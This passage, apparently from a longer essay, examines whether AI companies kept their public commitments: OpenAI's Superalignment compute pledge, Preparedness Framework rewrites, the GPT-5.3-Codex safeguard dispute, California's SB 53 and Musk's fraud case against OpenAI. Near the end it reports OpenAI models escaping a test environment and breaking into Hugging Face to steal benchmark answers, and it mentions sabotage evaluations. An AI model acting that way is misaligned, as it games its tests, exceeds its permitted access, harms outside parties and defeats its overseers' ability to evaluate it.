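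When OpenAI announced the test, it made firmer statements than any in the Harvard talk. It said that it would never sell users' data to advertisers and that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers. People who rely on ChatGPT have more reason to hold the company to these promises than to Altman's old opinion, because the promises address the harm he had described and OpenAI would break its word by abandoning them.

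### Nvidia's $100 billion

On 22 September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI would build data centres that used at least 10 gigawatts of power and ran on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would help pay for them. The announcement, published by both companies (OpenAI, 2025; NVIDIA, 2025), was more cautious than the coverage. Bloomberg published its story under the headline *Nvidia, OpenAI Make $100 Billion Deal to Build Data Centers* (2025), and Fortune (2025) also reported the news that day.

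| | The companies' announcement | The press |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's part | It "intends to invest up to $100 billion" | It is "pledging up to $100 billion" (Fortune) |
| Status | "a letter of intent", with details to follow "in the coming weeks" | A "$100 Billion Deal" (Bloomberg) |
| Timing | "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" | Nvidia "will invest", in stages (Bloomberg) |

A letter of intent records what two parties hope to agree. It usually leaves them free to withdraw from the main deal, though it can contain binding terms. Fortune and Bloomberg both mentioned the letter, so a careful reader of either would have known that the companies had not finished negotiating. RTÉ explained more clearly that the arrangement depended on a definitive agreement. It also reported that Nvidia's shares rose as much as 4.4%, to a record high.

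In early February 2026, a Fortune headline quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia's pledge to OpenAI was "never a commitment". This did not mean that Nvidia was abandoning OpenAI. Two days earlier, Huang had signalled that Nvidia's investment in OpenAI's next funding round might be its largest yet, and he dismissed as "nonsense" a report that he was unhappy with OpenAI.

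Huang was right about the wording. "Intends" states a plan, and even $1 billion is within "up to $100 billion". Nvidia had not missed a payment either. It had tied the money to working data centres, and the companies did not expect the first gigawatt until the second half of 2026. If the $100 billion were spread evenly over 10 gigawatts, each would bring OpenAI $10 billion, and it would have had to complete the whole project to receive the full sum.

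But Huang's answer addresses only the charge that Nvidia broke a promise. If Nvidia's leaders expected in September to invest much less, the announcement was misleading despite its qualifications. Board minutes or internal budgets could settle this. Huang's later enthusiasm for a large investment suggests that the intention to invest was real, but it is weak evidence of the amount they intended.

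Journalists who wrote "deal" and "pledge" exaggerated, but the companies also encouraged a more confident reading. In the same announcement, OpenAI quoted Huang as saying that "this investment and infrastructure partnership mark the next leap forward", as if the investment already existed. OpenAI also wrote in a summary point at the top that the first gigawatt "will be deployed" in the second half of 2026, but wrote in the text below only that the companies were aiming for this.

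### What speakers owe to people who misunderstood them

A hedge protects a speaker if it covers the point in dispute and listeners can be expected to notice it. Nvidia's "intends" and "up to" met that standard because they were in the sentence about the money. Apple's footnote about Siri did not, because it was small and far from the claim it qualified. Everyone in the church heard Altman's hedge, and he was hardly to blame if others later quoted "last resort" without it.

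The audience matters because some people act on what they hear. A Harvard student had nothing at stake in how OpenAI would make money. But a chief executive knows that an investor who asks about his strategy is deciding whether to invest a large sum. Under Scanlon's principle about assurances, saying "we plan to release only second-best models" could give Amodei an obligation to such an investor if both understood that the investment depended on it. One counterargument is that wealthy investors have lawyers and can ask for important promises in writing. But recruits usually cannot, and neither group could look up what Amodei had said, whereas Nvidia's shareholders could look up the announcement.

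Repetition makes a misunderstanding harder to blame on the listener. One person who misheard Amodei was probably inattentive, but if several people spoke to him separately over a long period and all heard a commitment, he was probably saying something that sounded like one. The number of separate conversations matters, not how often people repeated the story. Many of those who were angry in March 2024 had never spoken to Amodei and had heard about the promise from friends, and people can easily drop the qualifications from a cautious remark when they pass it on. Repetition helped Altman, because each of his remarks was a little warmer towards advertising than the one before, so anyone who followed his interviews had warning of the change.

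A speaker who learns that people are relying on a misunderstanding of what he said becomes responsible for leaving it uncorrected. His duty is stronger if he helped to cause the mistake or profits from it, and if only he can correct it. Nvidia must have seen the headlines within hours, but anyone could check them against its own announcement, so it did not owe the public much more at first. It would owe more if the negotiations stalled, because the companies had said they expected to settle the details within weeks, and outsiders could not know when this stopped being true.

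Anthropic had a stronger duty to correct the record. By the time its employees were answering questions about Moskovitz's belief, people at the company knew that he, an early investor, thought it had made a commitment. One defender said he could not blame Anthropic for staying silent when critics were so hostile to everything it published. That may explain the silence, but investors and employees were also waiting for an answer. A short public statement that the company had once planned to stay behind the frontier, or had never planned to, would have let them decide what to do next.

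Another participant in the dispute suggested that a company could avoid such trouble by presenting a policy as its current plan and promising to tell everyone clearly when the plan changes. Amodei could have told Moskovitz in 2022 that Anthropic meant to release only second-best models for the time being, and promised to write to him if that changed. Moskovitz could then have decided whether this was enough for him to invest.

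## OpenAI's written safety pledges and disputes over their meaning

If Amodei had given Moskovitz a written assurance, the two sides could have agreed on its wording but might still have argued about its meaning. OpenAI and its critics have argued about the meaning of two safety commitments that OpenAI published. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In 2025 it listed the safeguards it would require for dangerous models. Critics accused OpenAI of breaking both commitments, and each time it replied that it had meant something narrower or looser than they thought.

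A company that says its pledge was misread denies that its plan changed, whereas a company that says it learned something admits the change and can point to what it learned. The useful evidence about a claimed misreading is the original text, how people understood it before anyone had a stake in its meaning, and what the company did in the meantime.

### The pledge of July 2023

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to get AI systems to do what people intend, even when those systems are much smarter than humans. OpenAI stated its pledge of computing power to the team twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In the first paragraph, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further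 down, it said it would dedicate this share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

This was a fairly solemn commitment. OpenAI gave a number and a period, with no escape clause. Its warning that its research priorities would "evolve substantially" concerned what the researchers would study, not how many chips they would get. OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit, and researchers who joined the team could reasonably have taken the chips into account, since this kind of research is hard to do without them.

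Some people left out the qualifications almost immediately. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", omitting "secured to date". Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the team got

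The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. A few days later Kahn (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Teams could ask for extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's repeated requests.

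According to Tech Brew's summary, The New Yorker found in April 2026 that the team had received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The claim that the team got far less than 20% is probably true, although Kahn's sources were anonymous and people whose team has just been closed may have a grievance. Some of them feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they were named. Leike also said under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. When it defended itself later that summer, it argued about whom the pledge was for and gave no figure for what the team had received.

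### How much is 20%?

One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023 and doubled that number each year, reaching 80,000 in the fourth year. Over the four years, that comes to 150,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for one year.

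| Reading of the pledge | Chips in year one | Chips in year four | Total chip-years | Share of all OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, as the company grows | 2,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 chips, every year | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the July 2023 chips for three years, then 17% | 100 | 1,700 | 2,000 | 1.3% |

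The largest total is 15 times the smallest. The words "secured to date" rule out the first row, though many people probably had it in mind. The second row seems the most natural reading of OpenAI's words, because a company that dedicates a fifth of its chips to a problem for four years would normally keep them on it throughout. In the third and fourth rows, "20%" means a fifth of a single year's computing, spread over four years, which is a strained but possible reading.

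The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it might cover only the chips OpenAI was already using or also those it had on order. If another 10,000 were on order, every chip count in the lower three rows would double.

In this example, a team with 1% to 2% of the July 2023 chips would have had 100 to 200 of them in its first year. That is enough only under the last reading, and OpenAI closed the team before the fourth year, when that reading would have required it to provide more chips. So if the pledge was to the team, OpenAI broke it under every reading.

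### Who was the pledge for?

OpenAI said it had not made the pledge to the team. When a group of US senators asked in the summer of 2024 whether it would honour its commitment, OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", and that it was still upholding it.

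The same allocation of chips can keep or break a promise, depending on who is counted as the recipient. Suppose that, of the 10,000 chips, the Superalignment team uses 150, other teams use 350 for research on controlling superintelligence, and 1,500 go to all other safety work, such as stopping ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice.

- If the pledge was to the team, OpenAI has delivered 1.5%.
- If it was to the problem of superintelligence, OpenAI has delivered 5%.
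- If it was to safety in general, OpenAI has delivered the full 20%.

The 2023 text best supports the middle reading. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but also wrote that "we expect many teams to contribute", so critics overstate their case when they say it promised the whole 20% to one team. However, the problem OpenAI named was superintelligence alignment, not safety in general. It described the team's work as "in addition to existing work at OpenAI" on the safety of current models and on misuse, bias and other risks. On the reading OpenAI gave the senators, chips it was already using for that existing work could count towards the pledge.

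That makes "always intended" hard to believe. If OpenAI meant safety across the company, it worded the announcement strangely and left the public with the other impression for a year. The letter also replaced "the next four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no end date.

OpenAI may still keep the version of the pledge that it described to the senators, since the original four years run until July 2027. It could prove this by publishing how much compute it has used for safety since 2023 and what it counted as safety work. Without those figures, outsiders can't check its claim that it is upholding the commitment.

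### Did OpenAI ever mean it?

OpenAI never cited an experimental result as a reason for the change. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that safety needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. That is a respectable view about research, and it could justify moving chips from one group to another. But Altman and Brockman cited no finding that the Superalignment team's approach had failed. In a December 2023 paper, the team had reported some success in using a weaker model to control a stronger one. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, published the scores that had disappointed them.

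Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its compute. If they are right, OpenAI may have meant the pledge in July and stopped caring about it by winter. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would suggest that nobody in charge ever planned to keep the pledge.

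The lack of any agreed way of counting also suggests this. A company that means to hand over a fifth of a scarce resource has to decide how to measure a fifth. OpenAI drew up a new compute budget every quarter, so its budgets for late 2023 would show whether anyone tried to fit the pledge in. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that OpenAI carelessly announced an impressive number and nobody turned it into an allocation. That would be close to an insincere promise, though not fully one, and the difference would have been little comfort to somebody who took a job because of the pledge.

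### The Preparedness Framework is rewritten

OpenAI's second commitment, the *Preparedness Framework*, is much longer and more careful. It is the policy under which OpenAI tests models for severe risks and decides how to respond to the results. Under the version of 15 April 2025, the company tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

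OpenAI announced the rewrite in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and attached a list of 12 changes. It had always been free to make them, and it repeated its revision clause in the new version: the framework is "a living document and will be updated".

One of the two changes that attracted attention removed a limit on releases. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had previously said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. In its list of changes, OpenAI explained only that it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. A reader could easily take this for a change of wording and miss that the limit had gone too. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI could release a dangerous model with good enough safeguards under either the old or the new rules. It had been testing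 how dangerous a model was with its safeguards switched on, a method it now called flawed, and under the new rules it would assess the safeguards separately.

The other change was an escape clause. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may make the adjustment only on three conditions:

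1. It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It acknowledges the adjustment publicly.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this.

Fortune wrote that OpenAI might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could have that result, but Fortune's summary leaves out the conditions. Experts were divided over the new framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

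The reasoning behind the clause is sound as far as it goes, because safeguards on one company's model protect fewer people once a similar model is available without them, as happened with GPT-2. However, OpenAI would judge whether each condition was met, and nobody outside the company would have to agree. A group of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations under the framework, but the company's leaders appoint its members and may decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision.

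### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and thereby a new Californian law. The allegation concerned safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

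The disputed words are in a table in the framework. OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. The requirement therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model more than its sale to the public. It has no further condition, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, OpenAI writes that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" a model able to get round technical controls could undermine the company's handling of all its other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

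OpenAI addressed the point in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, before the Midas Project's complaint became news. "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous", the company wrote. It said the "intended meaning" was that a model needs these safeguards only when it has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no sign of long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not think the requirement applied.

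In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who responded, "From reading the relevant docs … it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI had a duty to clear up any doubt about its rules before the launch, not during it.

#### Which reading is better?

OpenAI has a fair argument based on the rule's purpose. The only misalignment danger it describes in that row depends on autonomy, and it would be odd to require protection against a danger that a model cannot pose.

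The rest of the framework favours the critics. An appendix lists several claims that OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". On this scheme, a model's lack of autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement. OpenAI would have had little reason to list it there if it removed the requirement.

At least one outsider had also read the table as the critics did, before anything depended on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that cyber was "the only category that triggers safeguards" against misalignment. (It also complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that safeguards worked.)

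The two readings place the burden of proof differently, though OpenAI could point to the model's lack of autonomy under either. The critics' reading required OpenAI to show that the model could not act alone for long periods, while OpenAI's own reading let it go ahead unless there was evidence that the model could.

OpenAI was poorly placed to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only after they happened, was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". According to the same document, US government testers saw the model still making progress and finding new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This does not show that the model could plan and carry out an attack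 alone, but it makes it less obvious that the model lacked autonomy.

OpenAI was more cautious about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability than about its autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not "rule out the possibility". Applying the same standard to autonomy would have required the safeguards.

In OpenAI's favour, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that the model rarely deceived anyone, although it was very good at sabotage when told to try. OpenAI also included a note pointing out the ambiguity. A company hoping that nobody would notice a breach would probably have left the note out, although one expecting a complaint might also have included it.

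The timing is awkward because OpenAI found the ambiguity when the requirement was about to apply for the first time, and resolved it in its own favour. This could have been honest, since people often notice bad drafting only when they have to use the text. Drafts and messages from early 2025 would show what the drafters meant. In any case, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release and explained why, but it chose to leave that for "future versions".

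### What happened next

California's Attorney General enforces the new law. In February the office told Nolan it could not comment on any investigation or say whether one existed.

The dispute resumed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who recalled OpenAI's defence from February. The model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", he said, "so where are the safeguards now". His question was a good one about those models, but the incident does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

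Johnston and others also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards. This claim also depends on vague wording. One of the threshold's two definitions covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston conceded that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. The other definition covers a model that plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. That seems closer to what happened, though it is debatable how new the attack was and how well Hugging Face had defended itself. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report.

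OpenAI's conduct in August was more reassuring than its answers in July. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded on 7 August that its coming Astra model might be Critical. For two weeks it had paused one kind of training on the models it planned to deploy next, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had moved some Astra work into more secure systems and stopped much of the rest until it could move that too. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released it two days later with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) explains.

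OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified" the safeguards. It halted a good deal, but some Astra training continued. Once it had written down its new security requirements, OpenAI could say that it was free to go on. A critic could reply that a list of requirements drawn up in the middle of an emergency is not what most readers expected. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after deciding that Astra might have become Critical, it was still promising that "we will evolve our Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had wrongly predicted its own conduct rather than broken a promise, but readers had been entitled to expect the rules to exist before the model did.

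The August changes are also relevant to the 2023 pledge. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Under the company-wide reading of the pledge, all of that extra computing could count towards the promised 20%, though it is far from what the Superalignment team had in mind.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

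Until recently, only the risk of embarrassment kept AI companies from rewriting their safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They may still change the framework, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how a developer manages them and whether it is complying with its framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Johnston thinks the law requires very little. He told Nolan that a company can pick its own safety plan and revise it when necessary, as long as it keeps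 to the plan and tells the truth about it.

The good-faith exception distinguishes between breaking a promise and lying about it, which people often confuse. If a court decided that OpenAI had misread its own framework in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have failed to follow the framework, even if the mistake was sincere. But its spokesperson's statement that it was "confident in our compliance" could still be lawful, provided that OpenAI believed it and had reasonable grounds.

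The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its record-keeping rules are stricter than California's. Signatories must attach a changelog to every update of their framework, material or not, describing how and why they changed it, with a version number and a date. They must also give the EU's AI Office the full updated text within five business days. The public may see only a summary, whereas Californians are supposed to get the justification directly, though they can wait a month for it.

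OpenAI responded to both sets of rules on 28 May 2026 with a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and their justifications in a changelog within 30 days.

### Does having to give reasons make them true?

These duties apply only when a company changes its framework, and OpenAI says it changed nothing in February. If its note on GPT-5.3-Codex only explained what the framework's wording had always meant, OpenAI had no modification to publish or justify. But if the critics are right about the original meaning, the note removed a safeguard requirement for some models, which sounds like a material change. A company can therefore avoid having to explain a change by calling it a clarification, unless a regulator is willing to dispute what the old text meant.

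Even when a company admits a change, it can satisfy a duty to explain it with a reason that nobody can check. In its 2025 list of changes, OpenAI said that it was giving less priority to safety drills because it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuous testing. That may well be the real reason, but OpenAI could have published the same entry if it had instead needed the staff who ran the drills for a product launch. Readers can't tell from the entry alone whether the stated reason is true.

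Requiring a company to publish its reasons still has some value. This creates a dated record of the company's explanation, so people will notice if it gives a different one later. Employees can compare the published reason with what they heard in meetings. Under SB 53, a reason that misleads people about how the company manages catastrophic risks could also be unlawful, though the Attorney General would have to learn of the deception before enforcing the law.

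A justification is much easier to test if it includes the evidence behind the change. OpenAI came close to this in August 2026, when it named the Hugging Face attack and the date on which it had decided that Astra might be Critical. Hugging Face knew about the attack independently, and OpenAI would later publish evaluations of Astra. Lawmakers could require companies to state in every changelog which test or incident led to the change, when they learned of it, and what they would need to see to change back. If no test or incident led to the change, the company would have to say so.

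Holding companies to their own words gives them a reason to choose vaguer ones. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. But it named the new framework as its official one under SB 53. In that framework, OpenAI defines the second of three levels of cyber risk in nearly the same words as the old High threshold, but omits the list of required safeguards that caused the dispute in February. Instead, OpenAI says that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations".

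This may just be lawyers' caution, and OpenAI has not withdrawn the firmer wording. But if another model like GPT-5.3-Codex appeared today, the Attorney General would presumably start from the new document and have to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were not "appropriate".

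## OpenAI's nonprofit status and the evidence of private notes

Outsiders who argue about OpenAI's 20% pledge have to guess what its leaders intended in 2023, because few of their messages from that year are public. A lawsuit over an earlier change has produced private evidence of what its leaders intended. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later moved its staff and technology into a for-profit company. Elon Musk, a co-founder and one of its largest donors, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He said they had assured him that it would stay a nonprofit while secretly planning to convert it. His lawyers obtained private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, around the time he and Altman were giving those assurances.

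### What promissory fraud requires

In California, a person who makes an insincere promise may be liable for promissory fraud. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) that a "promise to do something necessarily implies the intention to perform". Someone who promises without that intention has therefore misstated a fact about his own state of mind.

Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, lists what a plaintiff must prove. Applied to the laboratory that promised a hospital it would use method A, the steps are these:

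1. The laboratory promised to use method A.
2. When it promised, it did not intend to do so, and knew this.
3. It wanted the hospital to act on the promise, for example by placing an order.
4. The hospital did act on it, and was reasonable to do so.
5. The hospital lost something as a result.

The second step, proving that the laboratory never meant to use method A, is usually the hardest. A plaintiff can easily show that the laboratory used method B in the end. But under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law that judges often follow, breaking a promise is not enough on its own to prove that the promiser never intended to keep it. The promiser also does not have to prove that his reasons for breaking it arose after he made the promise. Without such a rule, anyone who broke a contract for ordinary reasons could face a fraud trial.

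A hypothetical example supports the rule. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who make a promise are insincere, and that nine of those 10 break it. Of the 90 sincere people, 27 also break their promise because circumstances change. Only nine of the 36 broken promises, or a quarter, were then insincere. A broken promise is some evidence of insincerity, but plaintiffs need more, such as signs that the person had already arranged to do something else when making the promise.

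In *Insincere Promises* (2005), a book on this area of law, Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass distinguish between intending to break a promise and having no intention either way. A laboratory that promises a hospital method A while still deciding between A and B has no secret plan to break its word, but it misleads the hospital, which will assume the laboratory has decided. The distinction matters in Musk's case because OpenAI's founders were undecided for much of late 2017.

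### What the founders told Musk

The founders agreed in 2015 that OpenAI would not be "organized for the private gain of any person". By 2017, according to Gonzalez Rogers, they were increasingly worried that advanced AI would need more money than donors would give, and they discussed other structures.

Musk took part in these talks. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of a call that September in which he said they had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, while a C-corp is an ordinary company. Musk thought the nonprofit should survive "in some form". OpenAI says the talks failed because Musk demanded full control. Musk told the jury in 2026 that his co-founders would not give him a fair share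 of the equity, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

On 20 September 2017 Musk lost patience and wrote to the others, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Gonzalez Rogers quotes several reassurances that Musk then received, including one through Shivon Zilis, who worked for him and acted as his go-between.

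| Date | Speaker | Words | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2017 | Altman | "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" | Opinion |
| September 2017 | Brockman, through Zilis | He would "like to continue with the non-profit structure" | Opinion |
| November 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | They "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there" | Plan |
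| January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI would "try [its] best to remain a non-profit" | Plan, or a promise to try |

None of these is an outright promise to remain a nonprofit. But Musk had asked for a firm commitment and said his money depended on it. When someone answers such a demand by declaring enthusiasm, the other person may reasonably take that as a yes.

OpenAI's account of October suggests otherwise. It says that Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, agreeing not to quit for a time and signing an agreement not to poach staff. It also says that they considered this but never accepted. If that is right, Musk was still asking for a commitment weeks after Altman's email, so he probably did not think he already had one.

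### Brockman's notes of 6 November 2017

On 6 November Brockman was working out what to tell Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Further down, he predicted that converting OpenAI would lead to a nasty fight, and that "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

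Musk's lawyers read these lines as a confession that the founders wanted a for-profit company, knew it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit, and kept reassuring Musk because they needed his money. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff referring to "knowingly false assurances".

OpenAI responded by publishing a longer extract and wrote, "No one ever lied to Elon". According to OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever were considering whether to accept Musk's October terms, saw that accepting and then converting without his approval would be deceptive, and so refused.

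#### Lines that favour OpenAI

The sentence after the one about a lie is the best evidence for OpenAI, and Musk's filing left it out. Brockman wrote that they should instead tell Musk about their current concerns and say that they wanted "to see the fundraising landscape". He had rejected one statement because it might be untrue and drafted a more accurate one, which someone who had decided to lie would have little reason to do.

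The founders also seem to have told Musk roughly what Brockman had drafted. According to Brockman's notes on the meeting, Musk doubted that they could raise the money but was "super supportive of us trying", and Brockman was pleased to have "a focus, a goal".

Brockman then wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Musk's lawyers emphasised the phrase at trial. In context, Brockman was giving himself a reason not to do this, but if he did it later, the note also shows that he understood why it was wrong.

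#### Lines that favour Musk

Brockman's replacement statement was accurate but incomplete. It left out that he and Sutskever had concluded that morning that "we truly want the b-corp", as well as what he called "the true answer", "that we want him out". Musk would have wanted to know both before paying for anything else.

OpenAI says the preference for a B-corp was no secret, because the two men had shared it with Musk and his staff. That is hard to reconcile with Brockman's prediction that Musk could "correctly" call them dishonest. They could both be true if Musk knew that the two men liked the idea of a B-corp but not that they might want one "just without him", as Brockman put it. In that case, they would have hidden the part Musk cared about most.

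OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking, but its own extract has a gap, marked by a bracketed ellipsis, right after the sentence about not being honest. OpenAI also left out several awkward entries from other days that appear in the January order. In September, Brockman called the talks "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" A few days after the November meeting, in an entry headed "our plan", he wrote that it would be nice "to be making the billions" and that the founders had been thinking that "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

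Musk's side was no more careful with the call notes. Its filing quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor", but in the notes those words describe the B-corp or C-corp he wanted it to become.

#### What the notes show

The whole passage fits neither side's account well. Brockman did not want to lie to Musk, but he did not want to tell him everything either. This resembles Mary's answer about her former boyfriend's illness, which was true but misleading. Such an answer could still be fraud under Californian law, which can cover concealment, though usually only where the speaker had a duty to speak.

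The founders had not settled on a plan either. Sutskever said that day that his preferences were "not set in stone" and that he could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman told the other two that if they were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". OpenAI says the entry ends with a list that ranks a B-corp with suitable control first and a well-funded nonprofit second. This is closer to having no intention either way than to having a secret plan.

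The notes are weaker evidence about September, when Altman and Brockman gave their first assurances. Altman was evidently not very enthusiastic about the nonprofit by 6 November, but he may have been more so six weeks earlier. Brockman's diary also cannot show what Altman was thinking, except through what Altman said in front of him.

### How far to trust a diary

People rarely lie in notes they expect nobody else to read. Brockman had no reason in 2017 to invent doubts about his own honesty, so his notes deserve more weight than anything either side said after Musk sued. The notes are also dated, which matters because people tend, over time, to remember their intentions as better than they were.

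People use private notes to think, and they write down wishes and fears they never act on. "We truly want the b-corp" expresses a wish. One has to look at what the founders did next to learn whether that wish had become an intention.

Brockman and Sutskever's conduct was mixed. In November 2017 they presented Musk with ways to raise more charitable money. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk congratulated them on a successful fundraising effort and agreed to a sale of digital tokens that would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, but turned against the idea later that month. If so, Musk was not insisting that every part of OpenAI stay nonprofit. He left the board on 20 February.

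In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk's departure, Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to "launch a new commercial venture". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Altman shared the plan four months after Brockman's entry, close to the three months that Brockman had said would make a commitment a lie. The for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, followed in March 2019, 16 months after the entry. The founders seem to have tried to raise money for the nonprofit, but only briefly.

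Diaries also expose scrupulous people more than careless ones. A founder who never worried about misleading Musk would have written nothing about it, leaving Musk's lawyers much less to quote. A lack of such notes at another company is therefore poor evidence that its leaders were honest. After this case, executives may also be more careful about what they write down.

### Did the cost of computing explain the change?

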